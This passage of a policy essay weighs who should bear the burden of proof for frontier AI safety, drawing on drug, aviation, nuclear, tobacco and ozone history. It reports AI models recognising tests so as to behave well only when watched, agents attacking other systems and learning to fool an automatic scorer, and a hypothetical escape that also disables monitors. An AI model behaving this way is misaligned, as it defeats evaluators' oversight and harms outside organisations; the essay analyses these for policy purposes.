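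A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. During one OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises no tests, its chance of passing 100 of them is 0.6 per cent. If it recognises tests at random, the chance rises to 1.7 per cent when it recognises 20.6 per cent of them, and to 78 per cent when it recognises 95 per cent. Random recognition at the 2025 rate would therefore do little to help a dangerous model pass, but recognition at that rate would help far more if the model mainly recognised the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved.

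Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test, but this will miss some cases. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it does not say so. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, has warned that models may aim for a good score in tests but behave differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

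Finally, a developer can change the danger threshold that it claims its model falls below. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for describing a change to its threshold for new weapons as a clarification when, in the paper's view, the change raised the threshold. The model fell short of the new threshold, but that does not show whether it had reached the old one. Developers may have good reasons to revise a threshold, and they can avoid suspicion by reporting results against both versions.

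### Industries where the seller carries the burden

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If a regulator has to prove danger, a company may go on selling a product that nobody understands. If the company has to prove safety, it can't sell the product until it has done so, which gives it a reason to investigate. Liability can instead discourage investigation, because a written record of a danger may later help someone sue.

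American drug law shifted the burden of proof to companies in stages. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety, but they could normally start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period. Since 1962, companies have needed the FDA's approval and have had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works. The FDA does not require companies to prove that a drug is harmless, and it approves cancer drugs with severe side effects if the benefits justify them. Requiring approval also makes patients wait longer for drugs that turn out to be good.

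Makers of large passenger aircraft must show that any failure that would cause a catastrophe is "extremely improbable", which American guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't establish this, since by the rule of three it would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. If an aircraft can fly on any one of three systems, and each fails independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

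| Product | What the company must show | Level of safety | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in the United States | Safety, and effectiveness in well-controlled studies | Benefits outweigh risks for the stated use | FDA |
| Large passenger aircraft in the United States | The design meets detailed airworthiness rules | Catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours | Federal Aviation Administration |
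| Nuclear reactor in the United States | "Reasonable assurance" that the public has adequate protection | A benchmark of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation | NRC |
| Frontier model under OpenAI's own framework | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Size of harm defined, but not its probability | OpenAI's managers, with oversight by a board committee |

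None of these regulators demands zero risk, and each can refuse approval. But putting the burden of proof on the seller does not guarantee honest or competent evidence. Boeing employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. The plane's flight-control software relied on one sensor at a time, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A regulator that lacks the staff or the will to question a company's evidence may approve whatever the company submits.

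The comparison with AI is also imperfect because engineers understand how aircraft and reactors fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. An advocate of precaution can rightly reply that poor understanding is hardly a reason to demand less evidence. But an AI developer may be unable to meet a standard that an aircraft maker meets routinely.

### How a safety case works

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a company that wants to train agents to find flaws in software might need a safety case showing that the agents are very unlikely to break into anyone else's computers.

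1. **Draw the boundary.** The company decides what belongs to the system it is responsible for. Here that includes the agents, their isolated computers and the monitoring software. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, warns that a boundary drawn too tightly leaves out risks the designer should address, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer can't control.
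2. **State the conditions.** The case covers one training run, with no internet access and a fixed set of tools. If any of this changes, the company has to revise the case.
3. **List the harms and set a limit.** For break-ins, the company proposes a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole run.
4. **Divide the argument into claims that people can test.** The company estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the agents try to break out, a 1 in 50 chance that the isolation then fails, and a 1 in 20 chance that the monitors then fail to stop them. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000, well within the limit.
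5. **Invite people to attack the argument.** A reviewer may discover that the flaw that lets agents out also lets them switch off the monitors. The monitors then add no protection, and the risk rises to 1 in 5,000, twice the limit.
6. **Keep checking.** The company watches for events that contradict its estimates and updates the case for as long as the system is in use.

The reviewer's discovery is realistic, given what METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. Unlike a rating of "low", a safety case states the company's assumptions so that others can question them.

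However, a badly made safety case can give false comfort. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the dangerous design flaws. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the case as paperwork to support that conclusion.

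### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This kind of training, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, had taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

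OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train a model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, set levels of recognition that block further progress, and keep records that agents cannot alter. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, adds in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alarm in time. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, when staff saw the alarm and judged that they need not stop the test.

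The guidelines do not cover later use of a model inside the company or by customers. thezvi thinks they would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an attempted escape as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He is clearly right under the method nuclear regulators use for near misses, because a blocked attempt is evidence of how often the safeguard will have to work.

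By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. But the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI. A burden of proof includes both a duty to supply evidence and a consequence if the evidence is inadequate. In June, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI had supported mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models but opposed letting the evaluators block a release. Under that policy, a company would have to show the government its evidence but could release the model even if the government found the evidence unconvincing.

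Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders went a little further, proposing that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed capability limit. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code.

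### The complaint that nobody can prove a negative

Nobody can prove that a model will never cause a disaster, so a sceptic can object that developers are being asked for the impossible. In an essay quoted by thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also concedes that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero, but writes that they can make them very small.

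Developers can, however, prove bounded claims, which specify a harm, the conditions and a maximum probability. To support the claim that agents under certain conditions attack their own test environment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, a developer needs about 3,000 independent sessions without an attack. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in a million, it needs about three million. An aircraft maker could not afford that many test flights, but an AI developer can run copies of a model as often as its computers allow.

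The objection still holds for failures that the tests would not provoke. A model might behave well until it gains control of something important, and millions of sessions without such control would not reveal this. Developers then have to combine indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", based on the company's experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

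Four independent kinds of evidence that each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five would together cut them by a factor of 625. If all four depended on the same mistaken assumption, such as that models don't recognise tests, they might provide little evidence. Anthropic lists unexpectedly frequent test recognition among the limitations of its argument. Its conclusion may be right, but it is an informed judgement rather than a measured upper limit.

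### Tools without a single use

A drug company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, but people use a chatbot to write poems, repair software and ask about chemicals, so no developer can test every use. Long notes that safety engineering also tends to focus on intended use. Much of the worry about AI, however, concerns criminals who use a model in ways its developer forbids.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by making a case about each serious harm instead of each use. A developer can test whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus without knowing everything people will ask it. Developers can also make separate cases for separate versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with stricter safeguards and gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted users. Drug law also allows some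 uncertainty about use, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA has not reviewed.

The objection is much stronger against open models. Once anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards, the developer cannot rely on those safeguards or on any stated conditions of use. It has to show that the model cannot cause the harm even after others modify it. Agents create a related difficulty because they can change the system that a safety case describes. OpenAI's agents, for example, turned a public German wiki into a message board that they used to work together, and a safety case limited to OpenAI's own computers would not have covered the wiki.

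### When a standard of proof becomes a ban

If no developer can meet a standard, requiring it before release has the same effect as prohibiting release. Florida's attorney general came close to demanding such a standard in September 2026, when he asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails. OpenAI could not meet that condition, however careful it was, unless some third party had a workable test for approving them.

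Regulators can avoid this by asking for stronger evidence as more people are exposed to the risk. Drug companies usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, and often on thousands before the FDA approves it. An AI developer could similarly have to show good containment before training a model, good behaviour under monitoring before its staff use it, and resistance to misuse before the public does. A failed test would limit the next step without ending the project. This should be familiar to sceptics who accept the evidentiary version of the demand for observed harm, since they also want weightier decisions to rest on stronger evidence.

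Grading does not help when the danger is very large and nobody can measure it well. Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. On average, release is worthwhile only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If the developer's best evidence can show only that the probability is below 1 in 100, a rule that requires proof will block the release, even if the model is harmless. For such models, the sceptics are right that the burden of proof amounts to a ban, at least until testing improves, and its proponents have to justify banning them.

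## What earlier technologies show about waiting and acting early

A government can hold a technology back until testing improves, or allow it until someone is hurt. The better choice depends partly on whether governments more often act too late or restrict technologies needlessly. Both sides of the debate cite cases whose outcomes are already known. Advocates of precaution point to tobacco, where governments acted decades too late, and the ozone layer, where they began to act on a prediction. Sceptics point to scares where the feared harm never happened.

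Researchers also choose cases that are already well documented. *The science of spin*, a study of how industries manufacture doubt, covers five cases, including tobacco, coal and sugar, partly for this reason. This is a sensible way to learn how the tactic works, but it cannot show how often a call for more evidence is a tactic.

### Tobacco

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939. Much stronger evidence came in 1950, when the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, against 27 of the others, so the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer. American researchers reported similar results the same year.

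In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, they decided to ask for more evidence instead of directly fighting the findings that linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954 they disputed the studies in an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers, and they set up a research committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, their strategy was to fund science that would create controversy and to amplify researchers who doubted the link.

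*Inhaling Democracy*, a history of cigarette advertising in West Germany, dates general international acceptance of the risks of smoking to official reports in Britain in 1962 and the United States in 1964. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. The FDA gained authority over tobacco products only in 2009, 59 years after the 1950 studies.

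Tobacco companies' own documents later showed that they had known about the dangers. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies and a 2006 court ruling banned American tobacco companies from re-creating them. The companies had also used voluntary agreements to delay legislation. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company shows that the industry knew such agreements were ineffective.

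S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s. He helped with the campaign of delay and later broke with the company. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought governments should do whatever was reasonable in the circumstances, which is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle.

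The history of tobacco shows that evidence of harm does not guarantee action. After researchers had measured higher death rates among smokers, the companies asked for proof of what had caused the deaths. Someone who wants to wait for "clear evidence" that AI has damaged the economy, as Basharzad does, should therefore say in advance what would count as clear. Tobacco is a poor guide to harms that nobody has seen, however, because smokers were already dying.

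### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart. The chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any such loss when the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The ban was fairly cheap, since manufacturers could use other propellants or pumps.

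The prediction then began to look less alarming. In 1979 America's National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had cut the estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay had thinned by about a third each spring. The models had left out chemical reactions on ice clouds. Sceptics had been right that the models were unreliable, but the models had underestimated the danger in Antarctica.

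In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible, from aircraft measurements, came out a few weeks later. The signatories later strengthened the treaty to phase out CFCs. A presentation by CHE (2013), a network concerned with health and the environment, cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 prevents 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Such figures come from a model of a world without the treaty, so they deserve the same scrutiny as a forecast of the cures that AI might bring.

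Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that the prediction of ozone damage led people to check for it. That is true of much of the research, but the scientists at Halley Bay who first found the damage were doing routine monitoring and were not looking for this particular harm. Scientists there had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. NASA's satellite had recorded the same low readings, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

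The ozone case is a good answer to the strict demand for observed harm, because the United States banned some uses of CFCs in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. It doesn't refute the evidentiary version of the demand, since the evidence was strong even though the harm was still a forecast. Laboratory chemistry supported Molina and Rowland's mechanism, and scientists had found CFCs throughout the lower atmosphere. A sceptic can add that the ban allowed other uses of CFCs to grow, and that governments agreed on international cuts only after the hole had appeared.

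AI is also harder to regulate than CFCs were. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and regulators could name the chemicals they wanted to restrict. Few people would have missed a particular propellant, but people may use the same AI model to repair software or to attack it.

### Whether AI sceptics are using the tobacco companies' tactic

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have followed a "Deny and Delay Playbook" on tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, and that calls for evidence-based AI policy could serve the same purpose. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess which concerns AI. In a 1965 hearing on tobacco, a cancer doctor told Congress that "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.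 The third, which concerns AI, comes from the 2024 letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

The quotations sound alike, but people who are right also ask for evidence. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Health agencies that kept recommending the vaccine could have used the same words as the doctor in 1965, and large studies later found no link. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging the camp that asks for evidence by quotations taken out of context.

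Suppose companies call for more research in 95 per cent of cases where their product is dangerous and in 80 per cent of cases where it is harmless, since an innocent company wants to be cleared. Hearing such a call should then raise someone's estimate that a product is dangerous from 20 per cent to only about 23 per cent. The difference between the tobacco companies' public statements and their private knowledge is what exposed them. OpenAI's long silence about its agents' attack on RubyGems is therefore a better reason for suspicion than anybody's choice of words, though it is still unclear whether the company knew.

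Casper and colleagues complain more specifically that the 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues left out some authors' company ties. One author was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and four others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, including Databricks and Together AI, but the article gave only their university posts. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but still did not name them. The omission was a real failure because readers needed the information to decide how closely to check the argument. A 2025 follow-up by much the same group did list its members' company ties.

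Authors' ties to companies do not refute the 2024 article, and a company that only wanted to hide its risks would have little reason to welcome the transparency and monitoring the article called for. The criticism that the article's milestones are vague would be just as strong if none of its authors had worked in industry.

Company money is so common in AI research that it can hardly explain why some researchers want rules and others don't. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88 per cent of AI faculty and 97 per cent of those working on ethics had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. The money may still influence which questions researchers ask. Hiscott reports that company-funded studies in various industries have tended to reach conclusions that suit the funder. Advocates of precaution have interests too, since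 many safety researchers work for AI companies or depend on donors who are already worried about AI.

Kayser-Bril, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, sees an important difference between tobacco companies, which said their product might be safe, and leading AI executives, who say theirs might destroy civilisation. He calls the AI executives' warnings duplicitous because they draw attention away from discrimination and deepfakes and may leave the companies to regulate themselves. But he also reports that experts for Meta and YouTube used the tobacco companies' tactic in March 2026, when the two firms were defending themselves against claims that they had designed addictive products.

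The AI industry is therefore on both sides of the argument. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, called catastrophic harms "entirely theoretical", while some technology executives warn of extinction. Both groups have money at stake, so no one can judge which is right from their motives. Kayser-Bril says the executives' warnings draw more on films such as *The Terminator* than on facts. He wrote that in April 2026, before the public knew that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

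### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Opponents of precaution cite their own cases, in which they say governments regulated a danger that did not exist. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 such claims about health and the environment and accepted only four as false alarms. Their review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An earlier volume, published in 2001, covered only missed alarms. The agency had looked for false alarms then but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

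Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
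| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The review is good evidence that critics of regulation often call a real danger imaginary. Their books had listed second-hand smoke, asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer as overreactions. But the figure of four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner took most of the cases from a few books attacking regulation. Nobody has checked how a random sample of precautionary rules turned out. Hansen and Tickner also say that missed alarms are more common than false ones, but these two volumes can't show whether that is true, because the agency went looking for missed alarms.

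The share of false alarms depends most on the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them had led to regulation and all the risks had proved imaginary, 36 of the 88 cases would be false alarms, or 41 per cent instead of 5 per cent. Some may never be settled, because a ban can end the research that might have shown a product to be safe. Hansen and Tickner put the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, much as sceptics put it on whoever alleges a danger from AI.

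They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Hansen also co-edited the volume that published the review, and that volume argues for precaution. Readers should know this, but it doesn't refute his findings, just as company ties don't refute the case for evidence-based AI policy.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group, complained in an article published by Cambridge Network that the definition was too narrow and that leaving the question of genetically modified crops open was indefensible. It also wrongly said that the review treated the danger of the MMR vaccine as unsettled. Hansen and Tickner report that the evidence does not support a link between the vaccine and autism, and they excluded the case because no government had restricted the vaccine. The group was right that the scare did harm, because some parents refused the vaccine for their children,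 and a definition limited to government action misses that harm.

The four accepted cases are also an odd collection. Only one, the cancer warning required on saccharin in the United States from 1977, is a typical rule about a product already on sale. In another, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because they expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. The other two were the slow approval of food irradiation and a vaccination campaign.

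### Swine flu in 1976

The vaccination campaign is the closest of the four to a decision about catastrophic AI risk, because officials feared millions of deaths. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people.

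Ford's decision may have been reasonable when he made it. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1957 flu pandemic killed 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. If the campaign could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, it would have saved $3.5 billion, so its $135 million cost was justified if the probability of an epidemic was at least about 4 per cent. Lawsuits eventually raised the cost to roughly $220 million, which raises that threshold to about 6 per cent. Experts could honestly have thought an epidemic more likely than that, since they believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing one.

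The officials' worse mistake was failing to change course. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. That would have been a trigger rule, but the director of the government's disease centre thought it would leave too little time to distribute the doses. British researchers then infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. Officials reconsidered the programme more than once but continued with it.

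A false alarm can be harder to recognise when the precaution might have worked. edie names the millennium bug as a possible case for the agency to study. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Countries that had spent much less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the effort was unnecessary. But they relied partly on software that manufacturers had already repaired, so they don't show what would have happened if nobody had acted. If an AI rule prevented a catastrophe, people might similarly argue about whether the rule had been necessary.

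### Past warnings and dismissals about AI

Casado's favourite example of a false alarm is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The alarm about GPT-2 was false, but it did little harm, since it delayed a research model by nine months. OpenAI also described the staged release as an experiment in how to handle more powerful models. Fraudsters have since used such models to write convincing messages, so the feared misuse did happen, although less dramatically than the 2019 headlines suggested.

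The open letter of March 2023 is harder to judge. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, asked every laboratory to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed it paused their own work. No catastrophe followed, but the letter did not predict one by a particular date. It claimed that developers could not reliably predict or control their systems, and the break-ins of 2026 support that claim.

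The warnings about elections were more specific and mostly wrong. Before the 2024 elections, many commentators expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Someone used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. But Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss things, but nobody has shown that deepfakes changed the result of the American presidential election.

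Other warnings proved accurate. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities warned that AI systems might learn to exploit flaws in the measures used to reward them. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer.

People who dismissed AI's abilities have often been wrong as well. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and OpenAI released GPT-4 twelve months later. Marcus was right that models would keep making confident mistakes, but anyone who took his title to mean that progress would stall was wrong.

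In these examples, sceptics have underestimated what AI would be able to do, and people who warned of harm have overestimated how quickly it would follow. That would fit the earlier point that harm need not grow in step with capability. But these are well-known cases that each side uses against the other, and they have the same fault as the books that Hansen and Tickner examined.

A better record would consist of questions written down before anyone knew the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included a question on when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The people with strong forecasting records gave a 2.3 per cent chance that it would happen by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Both estimates were much too low, and the forecasters, who also gave the lower estimate of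 extinction risk, were further off. This is a reason to distrust a rule that depends on AI progressing slowly, although one question about mathematics does not test anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

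## Benefits forgone and risks created by precaution

The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign was a precaution that probably killed some of the people it was supposed to protect. Sceptics of AI regulation think this happens more often than regulators admit. They argue that a precaution usually shifts risk instead of removing it. A rule that delays a medicine or weakens a defence can cause deaths without anyone knowing who died because of it. This objection applies more widely than the complaint that the strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because it also covers a modest rule whose sponsors compared costs and benefits but left out some of the costs.

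### Four ways to move a risk

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener gave the standard account of countervailing risks in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They sort these risks by whether the new danger is the same kind as the old one and whether it affects the same people.

| Type | New danger | Who bears it | Everyday example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same people | Farmers replace a banned pesticide with one that is just as toxic to their workers | Blocking a flaw-finding model protects hospitals from one attacker but leaves their flaws open to others |
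| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same people | A painkiller stops a patient's headache and makes her stomach bleed | Patients avoid a diagnostic tool's mistakes but wait longer for treatment |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Other people | A flood wall sends the water to the next town | A developer moves dangerous tests to a country with weaker rules |
| Risk transformation | Different kind | Other people | Closing a reactor spares its neighbours, but people elsewhere breathe coal smoke | Slower AI research reduces the risk of misuse, but a future patient dies of a disease it would have cured |

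Graham and Wiener think governments overlook countervailing risks partly because each agency is responsible for one kind of danger, and partly because the people who bear the new risk often have no say. An AI regulator judged only on AI disasters would have little reason to think about patients. Graham and Wiener still wanted agencies to act, but to look for measures that reduce both dangers at once, which they called risk-superior moves. Giving hospitals a flaw-finding model first, as suggested earlier, might be one.

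### Wildavsky on trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A regulator who forbids any trial until someone has shown it is safe prevents those mistakes, but also prevents people from learning how to avoid larger ones. Wildavsky compared accepting such risks to jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it the rest of the time. He added that richer societies tend to be healthier and cope better with disasters, so a rule that slows growth makes people less safe in ways the regulator doesn't see.

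Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, the prevention of particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from dangers nobody predicted. He accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. He preferred resilience for the rest, because a government that guesses wrong has spent its money on the wrong defence.

Wildavsky's argument works well for faulty chatbots and poorly chosen hospital software. It depends on mistakes being small enough to survive and visible enough to correct, and the single-event argument is about mistakes that are neither. But someone who accepts the single-event argument for extinction can still agree with Wildavsky about most of what AI companies do.

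### Medicines that arrived late

The best-measured losses from precaution come from American drug approval. In 1972 the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell reported that many new medicines reached British patients years before American ones, a delay he called the "drug lag". In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman reported that companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the United States before the 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness, and about 16 a year in the eight years after it. Introductions also fell in Britain, so the law probably caused only part of the American drop.

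In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that the faster approvals that followed gained patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, so the estimated gain was at least 2.5 times the loss.

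This is strong evidence that slow approval kills people, but weaker evidence against requiring approval at all. Congress made the FDA faster by paying for staff, and kept the requirement to prove that drugs are safe and effective. The FDA's caution also kept thalidomide off the American market around 1960, when the sedative caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies elsewhere.

Regulators have a political reason to be too slow. Someone injured by an approved drug can sue, complain to a newspaper or testify to Congress. The family of someone who died waiting for a drug usually doesn't know that it would have helped. Like AI harms that nobody traces, these deaths are missing from the evidence, but counting them would support the sceptics of precaution.

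### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's reactors stopped running and power companies burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that people used less energy as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. In a brief for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues attribute 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and give a projection of 130 from radiation. They think deaths from higher prices probably passed that total within four years, if their results hold for the whole country. That implies an average of more than 340 deaths a year.

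Because the shutdown could not undo the accident, the right comparison is with the deaths it prevented from future accidents. If each of those would have killed 1,362 people, as the first did on these figures, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if Japan would otherwise have had at least one every four years. Japan had had one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power, so the shutdown still looks like a mistake. The evacuation, also a precaution, caused ninety per cent of the deaths attributed to the accident, although it presumably spared some people from radiation. The abstract of a revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

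Germany closed almost half of its nuclear plants soon after Fukushima and set a date for closing the rest. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imported electricity mostly filled the gap, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Even the largest estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were far smaller. According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, local air pollution rose by around 12 per cent, and the extra deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of the cost. The published version of the study gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

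Both cases show that a country can make itself less safe by giving up a frightening technology. The damage depended on what replaced it, and fewer Germans would have died if Germany had closed coal plants first. Anyone who cites these deaths has also given up the strict demand for observed harm. Economists inferred the 1,100 deaths from Germany's nuclear phase-out using a change in pollution and its known effects, without identifying individual victims. Advocates of precaution want governments to accept the same kind of reasoning about AI.

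### Resilience against nonproliferation

AI rules could cause similar losses. A drug discovered with AI might arrive later, and companies might avoid useful work for fear of being sued. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites research finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35 per cent after companies faced the prospect of wider product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of what patients lost, but the drop suggests that even the expectation of a rule can change what companies work on.

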